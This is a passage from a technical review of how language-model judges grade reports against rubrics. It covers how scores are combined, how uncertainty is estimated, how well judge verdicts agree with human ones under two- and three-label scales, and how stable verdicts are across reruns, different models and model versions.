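Clipping also raises averages. If an agent scores 0.9 on one report and -0.8 on another, its average is 0.05 without clipping and 0.45 with it. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, leaves scores unclipped because a floor of zero would hide the mistakes its negative criteria are meant to detect. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, also keeps negative scores, on the grounds that a wrong answer padded with fabrications misleads the user and is worse than an unhelpful one. A sensible compromise is to store and average the raw scores and clip only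 the scores shown to readers.

Another way to avoid negative scores is to reword each fault as a merit. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a fault with a weight of -4 as the criterion "avoids this fault" with a weight of +4. The hospital report would then earn 8.5 points out of 14, or 0.61 instead of 0.45. This rescales and shifts all scores on a given rubric in the same way, so reports on the same task stay in the same order. But a blank page would score 0.29, because it avoids the fault. Averages over several tasks can also change order, because some rubrics contain more faults than others.

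A rubric that lists only faults needs a separate rule because it has no positive weights to divide by. *Autorubric* starts the report's score at 1 and subtracts the share of the total penalty weight that the report incurs. If the faults have weights of -4 and -2 and only the first is present, the score is 1 - 4/6, or 0.33.

### Criteria the judge could not assess

When a judge returns "cannot assess", the program needs a rule for handling that criterion's weight. Suppose the hospital report's cost table is unreadable, so the cost criterion has no verdict, and the other three verdicts are unchanged.

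| Treatment of the cost criterion | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
| Give half credit | 4.5 / 10 | 0.45 |
| Give no credit | 3 / 10 | 0.30 |

By default, *Autorubric* leaves the criterion out, which removes its weight from both lines of the formula. This assumes that the report would have done about as well on costs as on everything else. The fault also lowers the score more, because the same 2-point penalty is now taken out of 7 points instead of 10.

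If the judge can't assess any of the merits and those criteria are left out, only faults remain. *Autorubric*'s rule for fault-only rubrics would then give a perfect score to a report in which the judge found no faults. The program should therefore report how much weight it left out and withhold the score if the amount is large. It can also give the lowest and highest possible scores. The hospital report would score 0.30 if the unreadable table did not satisfy the criterion at all and 0.60 if it fully satisfied it.

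A criterion that doesn't apply should usually be left out of the score. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, drops a requirement from both the numerator and the denominator if the event that would trigger it never happens.

### Mandatory criteria

In a long rubric, a weighted average barely enforces a mandatory criterion. If the positive weights add up to 80, a report that misses one criterion with a weight of 5 and satisfies everything else still scores 0.94. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a closely related quantity "failure score retention" and treats a high value as a warning that credit elsewhere can easily make up for a core failure. ResearchRubrics has this weakness because it labels criteria as mandatory but only gives them larger weights in its formula. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60%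 could mean either dangerous gaps in core requirements or a sound report that lacks polish.

A gate is stricter. In Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, each professional task has five mandatory criteria, five that reward depth and five that mark excellent work, all with yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Otherwise, its score is:

```
0.40 + 0.35 × share of depth criteria passed
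     + 0.25 × share of excellence criteria passed
```

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 61 of 219 tasks, averaging 82.6% on those tasks and 22.6% overall. Answers that scored 0 still passed about half of the optional criteria, so without the gate they would have earned at least 0.30 for polished work on the wrong problem. Maloo argues that some documents fail as a whole. For example, in a plan for managing a litigious employee, one badly chosen goal can give the employee a legal case, however good the other goals are.

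With a gate, a single wrong verdict can wipe out a good score. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect report has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five mandatory criteria. With ten, the chance is 40%. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, limits its use of gates because a gate gives the same result for one missed item as for twenty, which discards information about what went wrong.

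A cap on the score is less drastic. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, gives 0 for failures such as breaking a project's existing tests. For other essential criteria, a failure caps the score at, for example, 0.60, and an answer that scored below the cap keeps its score.

These gates and caps all use pass-or-fail decisions, so a three-tier rubric also needs a rule for partially satisfied mandatory criteria. One option is to give the report 0 if the criterion is "not satisfied" and cap its score if the criterion is "partially satisfied". That suits a hospital report that compares costs incompletely, but not a safety requirement, where anything short of full satisfaction may be unacceptable.

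### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

The judge should return only verdicts, and ordinary code should calculate the overall score from them. The ResearchRubrics prompt shows the judge each criterion's weight and asks for both a label and a numerical score, so the label and score can disagree. Calculating the number from the label is safer, as is leaving the weight out of the prompt, since seeing a high weight could bias the judge's verdict.

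Code can still contain mistakes, especially in the plus or minus signs given to faults. *MA-Bench* had to correct 13 negative criteria whose pass and fail conditions were reversed. Rao and Callison-Burch check their program against examples they worked out by hand, including rubrics that list only faults and every way of handling "cannot assess".

Storing the verdicts also lets researchers test other formulas without grading the documents again. *PPTBench* (2026), which grades AI-made presentation slides, recalculated the scores for 18,000 cases under four alternative rules. Each rule reversed the order of 1 to 9 of the 630 pairs of systems. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed while changing how they were weighted and combined. Simple weighting was the most accurate method with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, and a more elaborate scheme gained only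 0.27 percentage points with Llama 3.1 405B.

Small changes to weights therefore seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. This may not hold for gates, because *PPTBench* kept its gates the same in every comparison.

### Putting an error range on the score

An agent's average score depends partly on which tasks are in the test. An error range shows how much the average might change with a different set of similar tasks. When an agent misunderstands a task, its report will miss many criteria at once, so the verdicts on that report partly repeat the same information. It is therefore a mistake to count each of the 2,593 ResearchRubrics verdicts on an agent as a separate piece of evidence.

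The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss of information with a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to AI evaluation:

```
design effect = 1 + correlation × (criteria per report - 1)
```

With 26 criteria per report and a modest correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same report, the design effect is 3.5. The 2,593 verdicts would be worth only about 740 independent ones, and the correct error range would be nearly twice as wide as one calculated as if all the verdicts were independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found an even larger difference in the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

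The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per report and treat each report as one observation. The standard error is the standard deviation of the report scores divided by the square root of the number of reports, and a 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. If an agent wrote several reports on the same task, their scores should be averaged first.

The bootstrap gives a similar range by simulation. A program draws reports at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps every verdict on each report it draws. It then recalculates the average and repeats all these steps, typically 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of these averages is the error range. Zhang, Wang and colleagues resample by patient, because one patient can appear at several stages of care. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap that resamples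 whole groups.

Two agents that worked on the same tasks should be compared task by task, since both will tend to score lower on the hard ones. In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch graded research agents on 65 questions with yes-or-no criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's agent averaged 0.692 (95% range 0.640 to 0.741) and OpenAI's averaged 0.620 (0.569 to 0.670). These ranges overlap, but the average difference per question was 0.073 (0.027 to 0.117), so Google's lead was clear. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the difference was only 0.039 and its range included zero.

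Sharma and colleagues published their overall scores without error ranges. If scores vary about as much across their 101 tasks as across the 65 questions, the error range on each average would be about ±0.04. Google's lead of 0.013 over OpenAI would then be too small to be convincing, but both agents' leads of about 0.1 over Perplexity are probably not due to the choice of tasks.

These methods need a reasonable number of reports. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors based on groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard formulas below a few hundred observations. In its simulations of grouped right-or-wrong questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable uncertainty ranges.

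None of this helps someone with a single report. Its rubric is fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the verdicts. The useful check is how much the score would change if a doubtful verdict changed. In the hospital example, changing the +5 criterion from "fully" to "partially satisfied" lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.20, so a person should check that verdict first.

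## How well do judges agree with people, and does the middle tier lower agreement?

ResearchRubrics directly compares three-tier verdicts from models with human ones. The table shows the macro F1 that Sharma and colleagues measured between their nine annotators and each of the 2025 judge models on the 303 reports. Each range covers the scores for the three research agents' reports.

| Judge | Two labels | Three labels |
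|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717 to 0.732 | 0.538 to 0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718 to 0.742 | 0.527 to 0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721 to 0.760 | 0.557 to 0.567 |

Judges' agreement with people, measured by macro F1, is 0.16 to 0.22 lower with three labels than with two, depending on the judge and the agent. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades better at distinguishing reports. If they are right, rubric writers should drop the "partially satisfied" label.

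The figures support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The two-label results were produced by merging two of the three labels after grading, and nobody graded the reports again with only two labels. Merging labels can only raise raw agreement or leave it unchanged, so part of the gap comes from the merging itself.

### The same verdicts, measured two ways

An invented example shows how large the arithmetic effect can be. Suppose a person and a judge each grade the same 100 criteria.

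| Human verdict | Judge: fully | Judge: partially | Judge: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 42 | 6 | 2 | 50 |
| Partially satisfied | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Not satisfied | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 29 | 100 |

Raw agreement comes from the diagonal of the table, and the agreement expected by chance comes from the totals.

```
raw agreement    = (42 + 8 + 22) / 100                     = 0.72
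chance agreement = (50×51 + 20×20 + 30×29) / (100×100)     = 0.382
kappa            = (0.72 - 0.382) / (1 - 0.382)            = 0.55
```

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the total penalty for disagreements with the total expected by chance. The penalty is 1 for a one-step disagreement and 4 for a two-step disagreement. For example, if a human rates 50 of 100 criteria "fully" and a judge rates 29 "not", we would expect that combination on 50 × 29 / 100 = 14.5 criteria by chance.

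```
observed penalty = 24×1 + 4×4                              = 40
chance penalty   = 32×1 + 29.8×4                           = 151.2
weighted kappa   = 1 - 40 / 151.2                          = 0.74
```

The F1 score for a label is twice the number of criteria to which both graders gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it.

```
F1, fully        = 2×42 / (50 + 51)                        = 0.83
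F1, partially    = 2×8  / (20 + 20)                        = 0.40
F1, not          = 2×22 / (30 + 29)                        = 0.75
macro F1         = (0.83 + 0.40 + 0.75) / 3                = 0.66
```

Collapsing "partially" into "not" leaves a smaller table.

| Human verdict | Judge: fully | Judge: not fully |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 42 | 8 |
| Not fully satisfied | 9 | 41 |

Raw agreement is now 0.83, kappa is 0.66 and macro F1 is 0.83. Macro F1 has risen by 0.17, about as much as in ResearchRubrics, although neither grader has changed a verdict. On 11 criteria, one grader chose "partially" and the other chose "not". These now count as agreements. The average also no longer includes the low F1 for "partially satisfied".

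This example could support either scale. Macro F1 and ordinary kappa are higher with two labels, but weighted kappa is higher with three (0.74, against 0.66 with two). Weighting doesn't change kappa when there are only two labels, because every disagreement is one step.

Macro F1 also has a different chance level on each scale. A grader who picked labels at random, using each as often as the human does, would score about 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. The ResearchRubrics results average 0.55 with three labels and 0.73 with two. If we rescale them so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these averages become 0.32 and 0.46.

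A difference in agreement remains after allowing for chance. The judges and annotators agreed better on whether a report fully satisfied a criterion than on how far it fell short. Lower agreement does not make the middle verdict harmful, because researchers can convert three-tier verdicts to binary ones later but cannot recover partial verdicts from binary ones.

The choice of scale can change which judge scores highest. Of the three judges grading OpenAI's reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest macro F1 with two labels (0.742) and the lowest with three (0.527). It was relatively good at recognising full satisfaction but relatively poor at separating partial satisfaction from none.

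### A real table from TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* provides real verdicts for the same exercise, though its judge, GPT-4o, is now an old model. The paper compares GPT-4o with human assessors on 6,742 pairs, each a sentence and the passage it cites. The full table, reconstructed here from the published totals and percentages, shows percentages of all pairs.

| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
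|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Partial support | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| No support | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

The graders agreed exactly on 56% of pairs, were one step apart on 37% and two steps apart on 7%. Weighted kappa is 0.51. The next table shows how the other measures change when "partially satisfied" is merged with either "not satisfied" or "fully satisfied".

| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
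|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 56% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Partial counts as none | 74% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Partial counts as full | 75% | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Counting partial support as none raises macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.73, nearly the same change as in ResearchRubrics. Counting it as full support helps much less, and kappa hardly improves. The results differ because GPT-4o gave partial support and the assessor gave none in 15.1% of pairs. This is the most common disagreement, and only the first method turns it into agreement. Sharma and colleagues used that method, so the size of their gain may depend on this choice too.

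### Does partial credit help to tell reports apart?

Sharma and colleagues also claim that the middle verdict does not improve discrimination. The overall ResearchRubrics scores are consistent with this but are a weak test. The agents' binary scores are slightly further apart than their three-tier scores, but a wider gap is useful only if the scores do not also become noisier, and three agents are too few to settle the question.

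A better test would check which scale more often ranks two reports in the order that experts prefer. The hospital committee might receive one report that gives only the price of treatment A and another that gives no prices. Binary verdicts would score them equally on the cost criterion, because neither compares costs fully. If experts consistently prefer the report with the price, the middle verdict captures a difference that matters to them.

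The TREC results show that three labels can rank systems well even when agreement on single verdicts is modest. With full, partial and no support scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the competing systems similarly, with Kendall's tau above 0.79. Averaging over many sentences hides a lot of individual disagreement, so a writer can't infer from the similar rankings that the verdict on one criterion is right.

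### Other evidence on finer scales

The clearest evidence that extra labels reduce agreement comes from a study of grading in school science. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short student answers with two, three and five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. With three labels, both were in between.

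Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Deng and colleagues tested the model separately on each set of labels. Kappa also fell, so the higher chance level with two labels does not explain the whole drop. But the five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant" as well as "partially correct", so they do not form an ordered scale. The study is good evidence that models are worse at sorting answers into more categories, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding one middle step to a scale, especially for documents far longer than a student's short answer.

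Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) report the opposite pattern in *RECITE*. They had language models revise the rules on who may join a clinical trial. GPT-4o then compared each revision with the one the trial's organisers had made, scoring it from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (full equivalence). It also judged, yes or no, whether the revision was acceptable. Ten experts rated 160 of these cases, which gave 200 pairs of human and model ratings.

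Weighted kappa on the 0-to-4 scale was 0.694 ± 0.096, while ordinary kappa on the yes-or-no question was only 0.292 and very unstable (± 0.286). Ro and Abbasi-Asl use the 0-to-4 scale as their main measure because, they argue, a yes-or-no judgment discards information about partial agreement.

However, the two kappas penalise one-step disagreements differently. Such a disagreement receives a sixteenth of the largest penalty on the 0-to-4 scale, a quarter on a three-tier scale, and the full penalty on a binary scale. Two graders who often choose neighbouring scores can therefore have a high kappa on the 0-to-4 scale and a low one on the binary scale.

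The yes-or-no question also seems to have set a stricter standard. Across the full benchmark, GPT-4o gave 75.3% of its own revisions a 3 or a 4, where 3 means largely equivalent, but it called only 20% acceptable. If acceptable cases were also rare among those the experts rated, a few disagreements could change kappa a great deal. The two percentages also show that asking for a binary verdict can give a very different result from collapsing a finer scale into two grades, which is a good reason not to rely on collapsed labels to predict a binary judge's verdicts.

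A third study seems to support a moderately fine scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which falls when one set of scores is higher overall than the other or when the two sets rank the items differently. Agreement between the human average and the model average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

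These results are weak evidence about the effect of a middle verdict. The study included no two-label or three-label scale, and raters could use fractions on every scale, so even 0 to 5 allowed far more than six scores. Agreement was only 0.013 higher on the 0-to-5 scale than on the 0-to-100 scale, and the difference varied between tasks. For chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale gave the highest agreement.

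The evidence shows that people and judges disagree more often when they have more labels, but not that a middle label makes them worse at recognising full satisfaction. A direct test would have both groups grade the same reports twice, once with two labels and once with three, and then merge "partially" with "not satisfied" in the three-label grades. If people and judges agreed less on the merged grades than on the two-label grades, the middle label would be causing confusion. If they agreed equally well on both, it would be adding information without lowering agreement on full satisfaction.

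### Why the coefficients are not comparable

CHARM-100, a set of artificial chatbot conversations from Rao and Callison-Burch, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In early 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 conversations on a four-level scale of how satisfied the user would be. All the results below come from the published table of verdicts.

| How the same 100 verdicts are measured | Result |
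|---|---|
| Raw agreement, four levels | 42% |
| Ordinary kappa, four levels | 0.26 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, four levels | 0.65 |
| Raw agreement, satisfied or dissatisfied | 76% |
| Kappa, satisfied or dissatisfied | 0.53 |

The judge looks poor if only the 0.26 is reported and fairly good if only the 0.65 is. Collapsing these verdicts raises raw agreement by 34 points, but the resulting kappa is lower than the weighted kappa for the full scale. Comparing the weighted kappa from one study with the macro F1 or ordinary kappa from another therefore can't show which judge is better.

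The mix of labels also affects agreement scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because unbalanced labels distort it less than they distort raw agreement. But macro F1 gives every label equal weight, so a rare label has a large effect on the average even if its F1 is based on only a few cases.

Correlations similarly look better when a test combines very good and very bad texts, because those are easy to tell apart. In Li and colleagues' study, agreement on the 0-to-5 scale was 0.853 over all six benchmarks, but only 0.582 for news summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The pooled figure would therefore be a poor guide for grading summaries. The study also compared the average score from twelve people with the average from six models, and averaging cancels out much individual error. GPT-4o alone reached 0.816, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, reached 0.596.

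For a three-tier judge, the full table of its verdicts against people's verdicts is more useful than any single coefficient. The table has only nine numbers, and readers can use it to calculate every measure of agreement and see which mistakes the judge makes.

### Where people and judges disagree

Most disagreements on ordered scales are between neighbouring labels. On the four-level scales in CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label in 38% to 58% of verdicts, depending on the quality it was grading, and was within one level of it in 85% to 93%.

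These near misses tended to be too high. Of the 28 conversations with the reference label "somewhat satisfying", the judge marked 27 "very satisfying" and none correctly. It rated 31 of 34 "moderately helpful" answers as "very helpful" and all 21 "moderately specific" ones as "very specific". On a three-tier scale, the same tendency would turn many partial verdicts into full ones.

GPT-4o made a different mistake at TREC, using the middle label too often. It chose partial support for 36% of pairs, compared with 25% for the human assessors, mostly because it gave partial support where they gave none. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* attributes some of these errors to passages that shared a theme with the sentence without supporting any of it. A rubric judge could similarly give the hospital report partial credit for a cost comparison when it only discusses budgets in general.

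One judge avoided the middle label and the other overused it, but both were more lenient than the reference labels. Deng and colleagues also found that their model was lenient and marked many irrelevant answers "partially correct". Leniency therefore seems to be a more common problem than overuse of the middle label, although the judge that checked quotations from clinical guidelines tended to be too strict.

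*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions about the work of five Chinese prose writers, and a language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3. One person independently scored 200 answers that Qwen3.5-397B had graded. Agreement between the person and the judge, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.71. It was 0.68 on 100 answers graded by GPT-4o-mini.

Most of the disagreements in AuthTrace were between scores of 1 and 2. A score of 1 means that the answer covers about half of the required points or fewer, and a score of 2 means that it covers most of them. Wu and colleagues also converted the scores to a binary scale by counting 2 and 3 as correct. This did not remove the disagreements between 1 and 2, because merging scores removes a disagreement only if it combines the two scores that the graders confused. Binary agreement was 82% for Qwen and 79% for GPT-4o-mini.

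Agreement also varies with the content of the criterion. ResearchRubrics found slightly more mismatches per criterion for the use of references and the synthesis of information, which often require a judgment about how much is enough. Mandatory criteria had fewer mismatches than optional ones, which is reassuring because mandatory criteria carry more weight.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when they compared two judges on binary criteria for research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as the strengths and limits of a method, compared with 21.5% of verdicts overall. With binary labels, the grader still has to decide how much analysis is enough, but the verdict no longer shows that a case was close.

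### How well do people agree with each other?

We cannot expect a judge to match one person more closely than a second competent person would. Ro and Abbasi-Asl report weighted kappas between 0.531 and 0.823 for their human experts, and GPT-4o's 0.694 falls within that range. This supports their conclusion that GPT-4o was not measurably worse than a typical expert on the 0-to-4 scale. But the range is wide, so a judge within it could still agree with people less well than the best pairs of experts agree with each other.

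Rao and Callison-Burch had 50 of the 100 conversations in CHARM-100 labeled again, without access to the original labels. For each quality, the table shows how closely the judge and the second labels each agree with the original reference labels. The first four rows show quadratic weighted kappa and the last shows ordinary kappa.

| Quality | Judge and reference | Second labels and reference |
|---|---|---|
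| Naturalness | 0.719 | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | 0.648 | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | 0.625 | 0.777 |
| Specificity | 0.549 | 0.565 |
| Factual accuracy (yes or no) | 0.642 | 0.622 |

The judge agreed with the reference about as well as the second labels did on specificity and factual accuracy, but clearly less well on the other three qualities. Its low agreement on specificity therefore reflects the difficulty of the criterion as much as the quality of the judge, while its agreement on helpfulness has room to improve.

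The comparison is limited because the reference labels are not independent human judgments. They were part of the process in which a language model wrote the conversations. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against using CHARM-100 to rank types of scale, because its only binary criterion concerns a different quality from the four-level ones. They conclude that the data do not support binary criteria as a universal default.

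Results on binary medical criteria are usually compared with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians in 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that their binary results, 0.72 to 0.76, are higher. But the benchmarks differ in their texts, criteria and graders, so the higher scores do not show that Sharma and colleagues' judges were better.

Physicians themselves often disagree about such criteria. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and clinical guidelines. For each case, two physicians who had not worked on it independently decided whether an AI response met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria they both judged, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756.

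GPT-4.1's 0.709 on the original benchmark is not far below that, although the cases and languages differ. The physicians' result also shows that a binary scale does not guarantee high agreement. They graded specific criteria with only two labels and still disagreed on about a quarter of the criteria. Poor criteria are unlikely to be the main reason, since both reviewers had approved 93.6% of them without asking for changes.

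ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) mentions a gap of at least 12 to 17 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best human agreement. Adding that gap to the judge's best binary result of 0.76 would put human agreement at roughly 0.88 to 0.93. By this standard, the 2025 judges were well short of the best human graders on long reports.

Newer judges have done better on a related task. In a spring 2026 study by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged research reports about as accurately as the average human annotator. But the researchers had removed ambiguous criteria and resolved disagreements between annotators, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models.

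### Which human is right?

Comparing a judge with one person treats every disagreement as the judge's error. To test this assumption, the TREC researchers had a second person reassess 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed. For pairs that the original assessor had labelled from scratch, the second person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some original assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some may have relied on what they already knew about the topic.

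This shows that 56% agreement understates how often GPT-4o's labels were defensible. It does not show that GPT-4o was more accurate than the assessors overall, because the sample contained only disagreements and relied on one additional person's judgment.

Agreement can also be inflated if people see the judge's answer first. At TREC, assessors on 14 further topics saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose from 56% to 72%. The topics were different, so the labels may not explain the whole increase, but they probably had some influence. Agreement rose similarly among the grant reviewers who had read an AI system's drafts before scoring. In AuthTrace, the human checker agreed with over 88% of the judge's yes-or-no decisions about evidence, but was reviewing those decisions, not grading the evidence independently.

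The fairest comparison uses several people who grade independently and treats the judge as one more grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes such a test for binary criteria. Three senior physicians graded the same 159 AI responses without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. The researchers then scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The physicians' scores give a human range for the judge to match.

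The benchmark accepts the judge if its macro F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet when the sample is small, because the interval is wider. With only three physicians, the lower quartile is also close to the lowest score, so one careless grader could make the first condition easy to meet too. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap between the judge and the physicians' average in advance, and accept the judge only if the whole confidence interval stayed within that gap.

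## Would the judge give the same verdict again?

An unchanged report can receive different verdicts when researchers run the same model again, switch to a different model or a newer version, or reword the prompt. These produce different amounts of variation and need different remedies, so a figure for a judge's "reliability" means little unless the researchers say which of them they tested.

### The same model, run again

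A language model scores every token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, the output often varies between runs on the same input, although it should be identical.

Rounding is one suspected cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many users' requests together, and the mix can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can decide the verdict when "partially" and "fully" have almost the same score. They can also change a word early in the model's explanation, which can lead to a different verdict at the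 end.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists two more possible causes of inconsistent verdicts. Some models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and other people's requests can affect which ones. Providers also change their hardware. Ayyagari had four judges compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero, which measured the effects but did not isolate the causes. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in close cases. On comparisons where its verdict changed at all, about 40% of verdicts flipped, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was affected.

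Verdicts on narrow criteria can be steadier. In *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade 510 binary criteria five times, and all five runs agreed on 99.2% of them. It probably helped that experts had already removed any criteria that two of three reviewers called invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

The closest evidence for ordered labels comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, in which three language models graded 15 Thai bar exam answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Agreement across three runs at temperature zero, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. With three grades, a verdict can change at either of two boundaries, so stability figures from binary grading probably overstate the stability of a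 three-grade judge.

Small chances of a changed verdict add up over a long rubric. If each of 26 verdicts has a 1% chance of changing on a rerun, and the changes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will change. If each has a 5% chance, that rises to 74%. The report's overall score may hardly move, but a writer who gets the feedback twice will notice the changed verdicts.

### Another model

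Changing the model usually has a much larger effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below.

All twelve judges had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing between them by correlation would have missed the 219-point spread. Correlation does not change if a judge takes 100 points off every essay. On a separate set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

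Rubrics with specific criteria reduce such differences but do not remove them. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to grade three research agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 binary criteria. The verdicts had a kappa of 0.53.

| Research agent | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
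| OpenAI | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| xAI (Grok) | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Claude and Gemini ranked the agents in the same order, but Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003, compared with 0.219 for Gemini). Gemini also scored OpenAI 0.15 higher than Claude did, but Grok only 0.04 higher, so subtracting a constant from Gemini's scores would not make them match Claude's.

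### A newer version of the model

Nagl warns that model updates have shifted grading severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. This was the largest of five shifts in Sunkavalli's essay study.

| Change of judge | Effect on the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points lower |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points higher |
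| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points lower |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see marks fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The shifts go in different directions, even within one model family. Sunkavalli used all the judges through one cloud service, so changes to that service may explain part of the shifts.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had open models score research proposals, fixing the exact version of each model to rule out hidden updates. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals, but the difference on the main set was too small to be sure of. Both newer models were better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

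After the third update, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Only the step from comments to score had failed, so a reader who checked a few explanations would not have noticed the problem.

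Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If only the average score has moved, the old and new scores can be put on one scale. If the ranking of the documents has changed, the old documents need new scores from the new judge. If the judge now gives nearly everything the same score, nobody should use it for that task. About 200 calls on a fixed set of documents are enough to tell these cases apart.

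Comparing only averages would be risky because very different sets of verdicts can have the same average. Suppose the old version of the judge gives 40 "fully", 20 "partially" and 40 "not satisfied", and the new one gives 10, 80 and 10. If these verdicts score 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5 both times, although the new version no longer makes most of the distinctions the old one did. A table of old verdicts against new ones on the same criteria would show this change.

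When the main concern is a shift in severity, a smaller check may be enough. Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% probability. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays. A simple correction using 100 human-marked essays for each version removed almost all of the false 133-point decline.

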